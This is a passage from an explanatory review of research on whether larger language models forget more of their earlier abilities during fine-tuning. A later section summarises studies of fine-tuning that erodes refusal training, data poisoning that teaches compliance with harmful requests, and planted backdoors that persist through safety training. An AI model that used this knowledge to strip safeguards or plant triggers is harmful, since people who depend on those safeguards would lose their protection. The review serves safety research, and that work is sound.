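|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese posts | −4.6 | +3.1 | −5.6 | −4.3 |
| Monetary policy | −12.6 | −3.7 | −6.3 | −2.7 |
| Meeting summaries | −6.6 | −18.2 | −8.0 | −13.7 |
| Python code | −6.8 | −2.1 | −9.5 | −1.2 |
| Science questions | −12.7 | −25.0 | −12.4 | −15.7 |
| Arithmetic, first set | −11.1 | −3.7 | −11.1 | +1.2 |
| Arithmetic, second set | −3.4 | +0.4 | −6.1 | −5.0 |
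| Backward transfer | −8.3 | −7.0 | −8.4 | −5.9 |

In both families, the larger model did better on the same five tasks and worse on the same two. But the larger models' advantage in the averages is fragile, because most of it comes from the first arithmetic set. Scores on that set move in steps of about 1.2 points, which suggests a test of only 81 questions. Without it, backward transfer is −7.8 for the 7-billion Llama 2 model and −7.6 for the 13-billion one, and −8.0 and −7.1 for the corresponding Vicuna models.

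The smaller and larger models also learned the tasks about equally well. The score just after training on each task, averaged over all eight, was 55.9% for the smaller Llama 2 model and 56.0% for the larger one. For Vicuna, the averages were 56.6% and 56.9%. Learning more therefore doesn't explain why the larger models lost more general ability.

The order of the tasks affected the results more than size did. After training on science questions, all four models scored between 0% and 3% on the monetary policy task, which has three answer options. After training on the next task, they scored between 59% and 76% on it. Wang and colleagues also trained the smaller Llama 2 model on the tasks in a different order, with the science questions last. Its backward transfer was then −22.1, compared with −8.3 in the original order. They did not test the second order with a 13-billion-parameter model.

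With LoRA, the larger model forgot less of the target tasks for Llama 2 but more for Vicuna. Backward transfer was −45.7 for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and −36.5 for the 13-billion one, compared with −23.7 and −28.4 for Vicuna. The smaller Llama 2 model scored zero on the science questions and both arithmetic sets after its final task, German simplification, so its average again depends heavily on which task came last.

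Later studies have reused TRACE without settling the question of size. *Gated Integration of Low-Rank Adaptation for Continual Learning of Large Language Models* (2025) trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, with starting scores within a point of TRACE's original ones. *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) drew its main results from three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. These runs do not show whether the large losses at 13 billion would occur again.

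### The same Llama 2 models on other tasks

Jiang and colleagues also compared the two Llama 2 chat models, training each with LoRA on three sequences of five tasks, with 1,000 examples per task. One sequence contained only classification tasks, one only writing tasks, and one a mixture. The table gives the change in points for the smaller model, then the larger one.

| Sequence | General ability | General ability with five worked examples | Target tasks |
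|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | −4.48, +2.38 | −19.60, −4.90 | −2.30, −0.93 |
| Writing | −3.35, −5.13 | −9.48, −12.18 | −5.61, −7.47 |
| Mixed | −3.39, +4.66 | −12.91, −4.73 | −4.69, −3.76 |

The larger model lost less on the classification and mixed sequences, by every measure, and more on the writing sequence. However, its greater loss of general ability there, measured without worked examples, comes entirely from the object-counting benchmark, where the smaller model gained 12.60 points and the larger one lost 1.25. On the other three benchmarks, the smaller model lost an average of 8.7 points and the larger one lost 6.4.

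The results on HellaSwag, which tests choosing how a scene continues, also count against the explanation based on starting scores. The larger model started 11.6 points ahead but did better in all three sequences. After the classification tasks, for example, it had lost 3.68 points and the smaller model 10.52. Jiang and colleagues cut each general benchmark to 190 questions, which gives a single score a standard error of up to 3.6 points, so only the larger differences in their results mean much.

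*CoIN* (2024), a benchmark for models that handle both images and text, compares two sizes of LLaVA, a chat model that can answer questions about pictures. Under LoRA training, the 13-billion-parameter version's backward transfer was 3.83 points better than the 7-billion-parameter version's, measured by a score for following instructions and matching the expected answer. This result agrees with the Llama 2 and Vicuna results under full fine-tuning, but it again concerns the target tasks and does not address those models' loss of general ability.

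### A pair with different learning rates

Scialom and colleagues trained the 3-billion and 11-billion-parameter versions of T0, an encoder-decoder model that had already been instruction-tuned on a mixture of about 50 datasets. They trained each version on eight writing tasks in turn, replaying 1% of the earlier data, and tested general ability on 12 datasets that were not part of the replay. The smaller model's score fell from 48.2% to 46.6%, and the larger one's fell from 65.6% to 64.4%.

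The difference between these losses is only 0.4 points. The smaller model's score moved between 46.6% and 48.9% during the sequence, and with the task order reversed, it finished at 48.8%, slightly above its starting score. Averaged over all tasks, the smaller model kept 98.0% of the performance it could reach when trained on each task, and the larger one kept 99.8%. Replay kept the losses so small that model size could make little difference.

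Scialom and colleagues concluded that pretraining mattered and scale did not. They trained T5-small, a pretrained model with about 60 million parameters, on the same tasks, and it also kept most of what it had learned. A randomly initialised model with 3 billion parameters hardly learned the tasks.

However, the two T0 models were trained differently. The smaller one used a learning rate of 10⁻³, but validation results were unstable at 11 billion parameters, so the team reduced the rate to 10⁻⁴ and changed the optimizer from Adafactor to AdamW. The larger model may have forgotten less because of this gentler training.

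This is also a reason for caution about TRACE, which used the same learning rate for both sizes. If that rate suited the 7-billion-parameter models but was too high for the larger ones, it could explain why the larger models lost so much on MMLU without learning the tasks any better, and why the gap nearly disappeared with LoRA. Researchers could test this with the method of Ramasesh and colleagues, trying several learning rates and comparing the two sizes at equal performance on the target tasks.

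## What do newer models of up to 80 billion parameters show?

The comparison on TRACE used models from 2023 with at most 13 billion parameters. Studies from 2025 and 2026 compare sizes within newer model families, up to 80 billion parameters. None of them finds that larger models generally lose more of their earlier abilities. But these studies also train the models differently from both Luo and colleagues and Wang and colleagues, so the results conflict less directly than they seem to.

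### Released models from 3 to 32 billion parameters

Harmon and colleagues tested almost 30 pairs of existing models, each made up of an original model and a version that a developer had trained further. They gave both models the same questions from up to 12 benchmarks. They then counted the questions that the original model answered correctly and the further-trained model answered incorrectly, and corrected the count for chance.

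Four series of pairs, all built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, allow a comparison of sizes. In the first, Alibaba instruction-tuned the pretrained models. In the second, it continued pretraining them on code to produce the Qwen2.5-Coder models, which it then instruction-tuned in the third. In the fourth, other researchers trained chat models on a small set of worked reasoning examples to produce the s1.1 models. The table gives the corrected flips as a percentage of all questions. The figure in brackets is that loss as a share of the model's above-chance score before training.

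| New training | 3B | 7B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning | 8.5 (17%) | 8.2 (14%) | 8.0 (11%) | 6.7 (9%) |
| Pretraining on code | 6.8 (13%) | 7.6 (13%) | 8.0 (11%) | 6.4 (9%) |
| Instruction tuning after code | 13.0 (27%) | 10.9 (19%) | 8.9 (13%) | 8.4 (12%) |
| Reasoning examples | – | 7.7 (12%) | 5.3 (7%) | 3.9 (5%) |

The share lost falls with every increase in model size in all four series, although the first decrease after code pretraining is too small to show in the rounded figures. The trend is less clear when the loss is measured as a percentage of all questions. After ordinary instruction tuning, the three smaller models differ by little more than the spread between repeated evaluations. After code pretraining, the loss increases with model size up to 14 billion parameters, then drops.

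The totals also depend on how much weight each kind of question gets. Harmon and colleagues sort the questions into eight groups, including logic, mathematics and language. If each group counts equally, the losses from ordinary instruction tuning are 8.5%, 8.8%, 9.0% and 7.7%, so they no longer fall steadily. The share of the above-chance score that is lost still falls, from 18% to 11%.

Questions labelled as knowledge run clearly against the trend. After ordinary instruction tuning, the 3-billion-parameter model lost 6.8% on them and the 14-billion one lost 23.4%, while the other two sizes lost 15.0% and 15.3%. The label is misleading, because the group combines general facts with counting objects and reading comprehension. Most academic subjects from MMLU are in the groups for liberal arts and for science and technology. Between the smallest and largest models, the loss fell from 8.7% to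 5.3% in liberal arts and from 6.5% to 4.4% in science and technology.

Harmon and colleagues contradict themselves on whether gains (answers that flip from wrong to right) also shrink with size. They write in the main text that larger models gain more from instruction tuning, but in a figure caption and the summary they write that larger models gain less. From the smallest model to the largest, their tables give gains of 10.5%, 11.0%, 8.9% and 8.2% for ordinary instruction tuning, and 7.4%, 9.3%, 8.6% and 7.6% for instruction tuning after code. Gains fall above 7 billion parameters in both series, but the smallest model does not gain the most in either.

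Some of these flips come from a change of prompt. Harmon and colleagues gave the pretrained models worked examples to show the answer format, but gave the instruction-tuned models only an instruction and the question. On MMLU, the pretrained models also had to answer directly, whereas the tuned models could reason first. A model's answer might therefore become right or wrong even if its knowledge hasn't changed. When the team gave the Coder models a chat prompt instead of worked examples, the losses looked much larger, mainly because the models wrapped their answers in code.

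The s1.1 series avoids this problem, since both models in each pair are chat models and received the same kind of prompt. Its losses also fall most steeply with model size, and at 32 billion parameters they are about half those at 7 billion. It is therefore the study's best evidence that larger models forget less, at least after brief training.

Even here, some of the decline in forgetting may reflect more consistent answers from larger models. The models chose their words partly at random, so a model can get a question right on one run and wrong on the next without further training. The correction for chance removes lucky guesses between answer options but not this variation. In the s1.1 series, gains also fell with size, from 9.1% to 6.2%, as one would expect if smaller models answered less consistently. INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model that Harmon and colleagues believe hardly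 changed during training, still lost 1.3% and gained 1.4%. A similar check at 7 billion parameters would show how much of the difference between sizes is noise.

The kind of training often mattered more than size. The 7-billion-parameter model lost 12.9% after further pretraining on mathematics and 7.6% after further pretraining on code. Chat models trained on large sets of reasoning examples lost between 2.9% and 28.8%, and Harmon and colleagues found no single factor that explained these losses.

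### The same training for seven models

Harmon and colleagues compared finished models, so they could not ensure that every size had received the same training. Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) ensured this in *CapTrack*, where they trained seven chat models on legal or medical material: Qwen 3 models with 4, 14 and 80 billion parameters, Llama models with 8 and 70 billion, and Gemma 3 models with 4 and 12 billion.

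For instruction tuning, each model was trained for one pass over 60,000 examples, half from the new field and half general. All models started at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, a tenth of the rate Wang and colleagues used for full fine-tuning on TRACE. The team then tested the models' best performance, default behavior and reliability in following instructions on 28 benchmarks, and reported each result as a relative change from the original model's score.

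Thede and colleagues conclude that forgetting is not consistently related to model size. The exception is citing sources, where smaller models lost more. After legal instruction tuning, each model family lost an average of between 4.6% and 8.2% on citation, mainly because the models cited the wrong sources.

Their more detailed results favour larger models more than this conclusion suggests. They report that the small and medium models forgot the most mathematics and accounted for most of the decline in how fully answers covered a question and how well they kept to a required format. The team found no clear pattern for reasoning, multilingual ability or the refusal of unsafe requests, and names no ability on which the larger models consistently lost more.

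The size groups are hard to compare because they contain different model families. The large group has no Gemma model and the small group has no Llama model, and results differed widely between families. After legal instruction tuning, for example, answers became 39.3% less wordy in Gemma, 35.8% in Llama and only 3.4% in Qwen. An average over the large models therefore partly reflects which families are in the group. Within the Qwen family, the models differ in architecture as well as size. The 80-billion-parameter model is a mixture of experts, which uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for each token, while the two smaller models use all of theirs.

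A test of English knowledge alone would have missed the forgetting in that 80-billion-parameter model. After legal training, its multilingual score, based on mathematics problems and reading questions in several languages, fell by 16.4%. But its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, rose by 0.4%, and its score for following precise instructions rose by 0.7%.

The model lost multilingual ability without improving much on LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tasks, where its score changed by less than 1% under every form of training. The models also learned different amounts, although all were trained on the same data with the same learning rate. Instruction tuning raised the LegalBench score of the 8-billion-parameter Llama model by 9.55% and left that of the 70-billion one unchanged. On a medical test about cause and effect, however, the 70-billion model improved more, by 34.20%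 compared with 17.48%. The results therefore do not show how much each size forgets for a given improvement.

The training method affected forgetting much more than model size did. With the same amount of data and the same learning rate, instruction tuning lowered scores by 12.66% on average. Direct preference optimization, which trains a model to favour the better of two answers while staying close to the original model, lowered them by less than 3%.

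### Comparing sizes at equal learning

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, dealt with unequal learning much as Ramasesh and colleagues had for image classifiers. They trained Qwen2.5 chat models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters on chemistry questions, using answers written by GPT-4o. Their main experiments on the smallest model covered five learning rates between 10⁻⁵ and 9 × 10⁻⁵, two ways of changing the rate during training, four batch sizes, and one or two passes over the data. They then repeated the supervised experiments with the larger models.

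Shenfeld and colleagues measured each run's accuracy on the chemistry questions and its average performance on six other benchmarks, including MMLU, HellaSwag and a test of programming. For each model size, they looked for the runs that kept the most old ability at a given chemistry score. They discarded runs more than two points worse than these and fitted a curve to the rest. The curve shows how much old ability a model loses at each level of chemistry accuracy when the settings are well chosen.

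The larger models started with better general ability, but all three sizes showed the same trade-off: no model reached high accuracy in chemistry without losing a substantial part of its earlier performance. Shenfeld and colleagues argue that this challenges earlier claims that forgetting decreases with size. They cite Luo and colleagues, among others, for that claim, but Luo and colleagues reported the opposite.

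If a larger and a smaller model lose the same number of points in reaching the same chemistry score, the larger one still ends higher because it started higher. Its loss is also a smaller share of its starting score, and by that measure the result is compatible with the falling shares in Harmon and colleagues' data.

The result also lends some support to one possible explanation for the large losses at 13 billion parameters on TRACE, that the learning rate suited only the smaller models. When Shenfeld and colleagues searched over settings, the trade-off between learning the new task and forgetting was no worse at 14 billion parameters than in smaller models. However, they tested only one model family and one new task, so the trade-off could still worsen with size for Llama 2 or over a longer sequence of tasks.

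*Towards Continual Learning* (2026) also found heavy losses at every model size. Five passes of ordinary fine-tuning on a science dataset reduced the models' earlier ability by 30 to 40 points. With subspace tuning, which constrains the weight changes, larger models kept more of their earlier ability than smaller ones and learned the new task about as well as with ordinary fine-tuning, or better. A two-pass experiment with models of up to 32 billion parameters showed the same trend. Extra size may therefore protect earlier abilities only if the training method makes use of it.

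### Translation and the amount of new data

In the experiments so far, the amount of new data either stayed fixed or varied in ways the researchers did not control. Liu and Niehues (2025) varied it deliberately in *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation*. They fine-tuned models on translation between English and a few other languages, then tested translation directions missing from the new data. For instance, a model trained on German to English and English to Czech also had to translate from German to Czech.

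One study compared two sizes of model in each of two families: M2M-124, an encoder-decoder model built only for translation, with 175 and 615 million parameters, and the Qwen2.5 chat models, with 0.5 and 7 billion. In both families, the larger model forgot less. The difference was clearest after training on 54 million sentence pairs that linked English to Javanese, Malay and Tagalog. On unseen combinations of these languages, the smaller M2M model fell from 60.5 to 53.0 on COMET, an automatic score of translation quality, while the larger one improved.

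However, both the larger and smaller M2M models became much worse at translating into Indonesian, which was absent from the new data. These models use a special token to select the output language, and Liu and Niehues suggest that a model stops responding properly to a token that never appears during fine-tuning. The chat models, which receive the language as a written instruction, were less affected.

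More data led to more forgetting. Most models lost little when trained on 117,000 sentence pairs from a different collection. To rule out the collections themselves as the cause of the difference, Liu and Niehues also drew samples of 12,000, 120,000 and 1.2 million sentence pairs per language pair from the large collection. Scores hardly changed with the smallest sample, began to fall with the middle one and fell severely with the largest.

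They conclude from these results that a model's size relative to its new data is a main factor in forgetting, with small models on large datasets most at risk. This would help explain why a fixed dataset can harm a small model more than a large one. But the experiments show the effects of model size and data size separately. A direct test of the ratio would check whether a model with ten times as many parameters, trained on ten times as much data, forgets as much as the smaller one.

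A larger model can also do badly when trained on little data. After LoRA training on the 117,000 pairs, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model wrote in the requested language 22.1% of the time on unseen combinations, down from 85.1% before training. When Liu and Niehues wrote the instructions in the target language during training and testing, the figure was 82.0%, and translation quality rose above its original level. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, trained on the same data, had no comparable problem, so the difference between families was again larger than size would predict.

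### How the newer designs differ from the task sequences

The table compares these designs with the two main experiments that found larger losses in larger models. The last column covers abilities the models had before the new training, not the target tasks.

| Study | Parameters | New training | Stages | Loss in larger models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | 1.1–7.1 billion | Narrow writing tasks | 5 | Larger relative drop, but mostly not after correction for chance in BLOOMZ |
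| Wang and colleagues | 7 and 13 billion | Narrow tasks of several kinds | 8 | Much larger with full fine-tuning, slightly larger with LoRA |
| Harmon and colleagues | 3–32 billion | Developers' own training, mostly broad | 1 per pair | Smaller share |
| Thede and colleagues | 4–80 billion | Half legal or medical, half general | 1 or 2 | No consistent difference |
| Shenfeld and colleagues | 3–14 billion | Chemistry questions | 1 | Same exchange at equal learning |
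| Liu and Niehues | 0.2–7 billion | Translation | 1 | Smaller |

Broader training data might explain why the newer models lost less overall. Harmon and colleagues include several models trained from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 chat model. OpenThinker3, which was trained on a mixture of fields, lost 8.4%, while a Nemotron model trained on reasoning about code lost 17.7%. Thede and colleagues tested the idea more directly by removing the general half of their legal training data. Some abilities declined more without the general data, and others declined less. They ran this test only on models with 8 to 14 billion parameters.

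There is less reason to think that narrow data reverses the effect of size. The 14-billion-parameter version of Nemotron lost 14.9%, less than the 7-billion one, though both had the same narrow focus. The chemistry questions in *RL's Razor* were narrow too, and larger models did no worse on them.

A model's score before the new training mainly affects how far we can trust measurements of its forgetting. The Qwen2.5 models in Harmon and colleagues' study started above chance, at about 50% or more, whereas the BLOOMZ models started close to chance on MMLU. The higher starting scores make the newer comparisons easier to interpret, but they can't explain the result on TRACE, where the larger models also started well above chance.

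The number of stages is harder to rule out as an explanation, because damage could build up over eight tasks without being visible after a single round of training. The closest case in the newer work is the Coder series, which had two stages, pretraining on code and then instruction tuning. Over both stages, the above-chance score fell from 50.9% to 40.4% at 3 billion parameters, from 60.4% to 54.9% at 7 billion, from 71.8% to 65.8% at 14 billion and from 74.6% to 71.2% at 32 billion. The smallest model lost about a fifth of its score and the largest about a twentieth. Part of the fall may come from the change of prompt between the pretrained and instruction-tuned models, but there is no sign that a second stage hurt the larger models more.

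A further stage can even reverse most of an earlier loss. In the experiments by Thede and colleagues, legal instruction tuning lowered the Llama models' scores for following instructions by 13.5% on average. After a second stage, which used preference training, the scores were only 1.7% below their starting level. Forgetting therefore depends on the content of the stages as well as their number. Both of these two-stage cases used much broader data than the tasks in TRACE.

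*Dynamic Proxy-Mixing* (2026) uses true sequences of instruction tasks at more than one model size. It aims to work out on a small model how much old data a larger one should replay. It compares the sizes by relative drops on the target tasks, because absolute losses differ between small and large models even when the relative pattern across tasks is similar. The comparison covers forgetting within the sequence, whereas the dispute over TRACE is about general ability.

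Harmon and colleagues and Thede and colleagues both test models well above 14 billion parameters, but neither group trains a model on a series of narrow tasks. Luo and colleagues do so with Qwen2.5 and report larger losses in larger models, but they stop at 14 billion. An experiment connecting the two lines of work would train one recent model family, at sizes from about 7 to 70 billion parameters, on a TRACE-like sequence of tasks, tuning the training settings separately for each size.

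## Does safety training wear off faster in larger models?

Developers train chat models to refuse some requests, such as requests for help with a crime. Later fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken these refusals as a side effect, much as the Llama 2 models lost exam knowledge on TRACE. Fine-tuning on data that include answers to harmful requests also teaches the model to comply, so any rise in harmful answers is partly forgetting and partly new learning. The main evidence that larger models are more vulnerable comes from training on harmful data, so it does not show that harmless updates also do more damage to larger models.

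### Harmless data can remove most refusals

In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) did the safety training themselves, training the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model on 5,000 harmful requests paired with refusals and 5,000 requests that only looked harmful. They then fine-tuned it with LoRA on a harmless task and measured its attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that get an unsafe answer. The rate was 66.0% after training on grade-school mathematics, 46.4% after Python programming and 6.2% after sorting film reviews into positive and negative. The rate therefore varied about tenfold between tasks, even though the model's size stayed the same. The team also tested Mistral-7B and the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, but testing only one size from each family cannot show how size affects the loss of safety training.

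Fine-tuning on very little data can weaken safety training. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), full fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples raised the attack success rate of a Llama 3 chat model to 75.4%. In two versions with extra safety training, apparently on 256 and 10,000 examples, the rate rose from 0% to 85.7% and 59.6% respectively. Two other skills the models had learned declined much less, which suggests that refusals are unusually fragile. This comparison is rough because attack success and task accuracy are different scales, and it does not test the effect of model size.

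Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, attribute this fragility to models' use of stock phrases to refuse requests. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 chat model began half of its answers to harmful requests with "I cannot provide information". When the team trained a model to give the same refusal to every harmful request, the model learned that sentence within about 100 steps, as quickly as it learned an unrelated sentence. They argue that a model can overwrite such a phrase as easily as it learned it.

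The team also trained models to explain what was wrong with each request, which helped only somewhat. Mistral-7B gave harmful answers to 10.5% of test requests after this safety training and to 70.1% after further training on harmless data. Versions trained on other kinds of refusal ended between 73.2% and 86.5%. Stock phrases can therefore be only part of the reason safety training wears off, at least in the models of 7 to 8 billion parameters the team tested.

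### The order of training, and who loses protection

Ung, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting*, asked whether safety training is more easily lost than other training. They trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model on a safety task and a question-answering task, one after the other in either order, with 2,261 examples of each. The safety tasks were recognising toxic statements about groups of people, answering questions without relying on stereotypes, and responding well to someone who objects to an offensive remark.

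The table shows how many percentage points the model lost on the task it learned first. Each cell gives the loss on the question-answering task, then on the safety task.

| Question-answering task | Toxic statements | Stereotypes | Responses to objections |
|---|---|---|---|
| School science | 0.10, 6.87 | 1.02, 43.45 | 0.38, 3.21 |
| Common sense, five options | −0.05, 3.98 | 16.87, 46.85 | −0.03, 0.84 |
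| Common sense, yes or no | 9.29, 38.05 | 7.37, 13.52 | −1.00, 4.36 |

The model lost more on the safety task in all nine pairs, with an average loss of 17.9 points compared with 3.8 on the question-answering tasks. Part of this gap comes from the starting scores. The model scored above 90% on every safety task but only 61.1% on the yes-or-no questions, where guessing would score 50%. After training on the stereotype task, it lost two thirds of its above-chance score on those questions. When the order was reversed, it lost only about a fifth of its above-chance score on stereotypes, so by this measure it lost more on the yes-or-no questions in that pair.

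The losses were also uneven across groups. Whichever question-answering task followed, the model's ability to recognise toxic statements fell most for statements about Muslims. Statements about Jewish people and Native Americans were among the five worst affected of 13 categories. The largest gap between one group's loss and the average loss was 10.09 points. An overall safety score can therefore greatly understate the loss of protection for some groups.

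Ung and colleagues explain the difference between tasks by the shape of the loss, the error that training tries to reduce. At the end of safety training, the weights sit near a minimum of the safety loss. If later training moves the weights by a distance d, the safety loss rises by at most about:

½ × ρ × d²

Here ρ is the curvature of the loss in its steepest direction. The same change in weights can do more damage around a sharp minimum, where ρ is large, than around a flat one. Two of the three safety tasks had much sharper minima than the question-answering tasks. Across all six tasks, curvature accounted for 85% of the variation in average forgetting, though six tasks are few for such a fit. Ung and colleagues tested only one model size, so their results do not show whether safety minima are sharper in larger models or whether training moves larger models further. Their tasks also do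 not measure refusals, because they chose a base model to keep refusals from interfering with the experiment.

### Comparing sizes after harmless training

Wang and colleagues checked the safety of the 7- and 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat models after fine-tuning them on the TRACE sequence. They gave the models 178 prompts asking for hateful content, and GPT-4 compared each fine-tuned model's answers with the original model's. Most comparisons were ties, and the team concluded that the sequence had little effect on safety. They plot the rates only for the larger model, so readers could miss a modest difference between the sizes.

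GPT-4 could detect a decline, despite the ties. In a similar comparison on ordinary instructions, the answers after full fine-tuning lost 58% of the time and won 12%. The larger model had also lost much of its general ability, so a model can become less capable and still refuse hateful requests.

Wang and colleagues' result looks far better than that of Alssum and colleagues, though both teams used Llama 2. Wang's team started from Meta's finished chat models, while Alssum's team added its own safety training to a base model. The test prompts also differed, and refusals of hateful content may last longer than refusals of other requests.

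*Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing the effect of size. The team used LoRA to fine-tune Llama chat models with 1 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion. They trained each model on five harmless datasets, under four settings, for five passes. They then sent it 1,840 unsafe requests and used an automated judge to count the harmful answers.

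On average, only the 1-billion-parameter Llama model became more harmful. The 8-billion Llama and Qwen models ended close to where they started, and the 4-billion Qwen model, which had given many harmful answers at the start, became safer. The smaller model therefore did worse than the larger one in the Llama family but better in the Qwen family.

This result does not prove that larger models are better at retaining refusals. The 8-billion-parameter models improved less on the new tasks, so they may simply have changed less. Harmful answers generally became more common during the first two passes and then declined, so stopping earlier could have given a different result. The two Llama models also come from different releases.

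Models trained on multiple-choice or yes-or-no questions sometimes replied to an unsafe request with a single letter or word, and the judge marked many of these useless replies from the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model as harmful. If small models give such replies more often, this kind of test could make them look less safe when they have actually become less capable.

Thede and colleagues, who tested models with up to 80 billion parameters, likewise found no clear pattern in refusals. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that training on mathematics substantially reduced safety in a Gemma 2 model with 2 billion parameters and a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion, but the models belong to different families, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of size. None of this work shows refusals wearing off faster in larger models when the new data are harmless.

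### Larger models and harmful examples

Adding harmful examples to training data is called data poisoning. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (Wan, Wallace and colleagues, 2023), an early comparison of model sizes, found mixed results in encoder-decoder models with 770 million, 3 billion and 11 billion parameters. In one experiment, 100 bad examples taught the models to treat negative texts as positive whenever a certain name appeared. The two larger models made this mistake almost every time, more than twice as often as the smallest.

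In the other experiment, the bad examples were meant to make the models fail at any task that mentioned the name. The smallest model's average score fell by 36.9 points and the largest model's by 25.0. The largest model was therefore less vulnerable than the smallest to this kind of bad data, although larger models were more vulnerable to the kind used in the first experiment. Neither experiment involved refusals.

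Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) ran a much larger test in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, using 24 safety-trained open models from eight series, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They trained the models with LoRA on 5,000 examples. Up to 2% of these were compliant answers to harmful requests, and the rest were passages from books. They then gave each model 50 harmful requests, and another model scored the answers from 0 to 1. Learned harmfulness is the score after training minus the score before.

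To estimate the effect of size, the team fitted a regression of this form:

learned harmfulness = a + b × log(number of parameters)

The constant a varies with the model series and the share of harmful data, so b describes the trend within a series. The estimate of b was 0.037 after one pass over the data, 0.062 after two, and 0.063 after five (standard error 0.020, p = 0.001), so most of the trend appeared in the first two passes.

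The estimated rise in learned harmfulness for a tenfold increase in model size depends on the base of the logarithm, which Bowen and colleagues do not give. With the natural logarithm, the usual choice in regressions, the rise is 0.063 × 2.303, or about 0.145 on the 0-to-1 scale, more than twice the 0.063 rise with base 10. The standard error implies a 95% range of roughly 0.06 to 0.24 with the natural logarithm and 0.02 to 0.10 with base 10, so the trend is positive either way.

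The p-value also deserves some caution. Results from related models are not independent, and the paper describes its correction for this inconsistently, first as grouping results by model and then as grouping them by series. If the grouping was by series, there were only eight groups, which is a small number for such a correction.

Gemma 2 showed the opposite trend. Its larger versions learned harmful behaviour less than its smaller ones did, with an estimated b of −0.063 after five passes, as steep as the overall trend. Bowen and colleagues chose to examine Gemma 2 because it looked unusual, which tends to exaggerate a result. After adjusting for that selection, they still put the probability of a reversed trend at 96%. The reversal may have occurred because the smallest Gemma 2 model was more vulnerable than other models of its size, rather than because the larger ones were especially robust.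 They also suggest distillation, in which a model learns from another model's outputs, as a possible cause.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that model size had almost no effect on planting a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only after a certain trigger. In models trained from scratch with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, 250 bad documents had a similar effect, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The trend with size was also weak in Bowen and colleagues' own backdoor experiment (b = 0.024, p = 0.129). Larger models may therefore be more vulnerable to some kinds of bad data but not to others.

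### Does faster learning mean faster forgetting?

Bowen and colleagues' harmfulness score combines a model's willingness to answer with the quality of its answer, because the scoring model gives specific, convincing answers higher scores. This makes sense for judging the danger of misuse, but it means the score can rise with model size even if models of all sizes lose the same share of their refusals. Their main result therefore doesn't establish that safety training wears off more easily in larger models.

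Suppose a small and a large model both refuse every harmful request at first, and both answer 40% of them after training. If the small model's answers score 0.5 on average and the large model's score 0.8, their learned harmfulness is 0.20 and 0.32, even though they refuse equally often. The 0.12 difference is close to the estimated effect of a tenfold increase in size, if the estimate uses natural logarithms. Counting refusals separately would show how much of the trend comes from higher-scoring answers.

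Even a real difference in refusals between larger and smaller models would have two possible explanations. One is that larger models pick up harmful behaviour faster because they generally learn faster. Bowen and colleagues note that larger models are generally more sample-efficient, meaning that they learn more from each example. The other is that safety training is easier to remove from larger models.

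The experiments by Wan and colleagues give some support to the sample-efficiency explanation. Their larger models learned faster to treat text containing a name as positive, which they link to sample efficiency, although learning this did not require the models to stop refusing requests. Bowen and colleagues likewise found that larger models learned political bias faster (b = 0.040, p = 0.022). Neither result is decisive. The largest model was the least affected in the other experiment by Wan and colleagues, and the bias score uses a different scale from the harmfulness score.

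A model that learns something quickly does not necessarily lose it quickly. Zhang and colleagues found that fixed refusals were both learned and lost quickly, but they compared kinds of answers rather than model sizes. In *Sleeper Agents*, which Bowen and colleagues cite, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) found that later safety training was less effective at removing a planted backdoor from larger models. If larger models simply overwrote old behaviour faster, the backdoor should have been easier to remove from them.

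To separate the explanations, Bowen and colleagues propose testing whether the trend with size is stronger for harmful behaviour than for harmless behaviour. Researchers could, for example, teach models of several sizes a harmless new habit from the same number of examples and count how often each model shows it. If the habit becomes more common with size as steeply as compliance with harmful requests does, sample efficiency is enough to explain the trend. If compliance rises more steeply, the safety training itself is probably easier to undo in larger models. None of the later studies discussed here made this comparison across sizes, and it's possible that no one has.

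Bowen and colleagues' data may already contain part of the answer. One version of their training set had no harmful examples, but they report no separate trend with model size for it. Comparing refusals before and after training on that version would show whether harmless data erode safety more in larger models. Subtracting this drop in refusals from the drop with harmful examples would give the additional effect of the harmful examples at each size.

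## Is the knowledge lost, or only no longer expressed?

A lower exam score doesn't show whether a model has lost the knowledge or still has it but no longer uses it when asked. The difference matters when comparing model sizes, because if larger models pick up the habits of their new training faster, they could lose more points without losing more knowledge.

### A headline instead of an answer

Suppose the developer's model has just finished training on headlines and is given a multiple-choice question about which gas plants absorb for photosynthesis: (A) oxygen, (B) carbon dioxide, (C) nitrogen or (D) helium. Before the training, the model answered "B". Now it writes "Plants absorb carbon dioxide to make food", which is a reasonable headline and contains the right answer, but a scoring program that looks for a letter marks it wrong.

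Instead of letting the model write an answer, other tests compare the probabilities it gives to the four letters as the next token and take the highest. Suppose the model gives 97% to words that could begin a headline, 2% to B and 1% to the other three letters together. B is still the most likely letter, so the answer counts as correct. But if an earlier task had taught the model to answer "A" very often, A might rise to 3%, and the model would fail the question without having forgotten anything about plants.

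The larger Llama 2 model probably got its worst reasoning scores on TRACE because it didn't answer in the expected form. That can't explain its loss on MMLU, where the team compared the probabilities of the options, so the model didn't have to write an answer.

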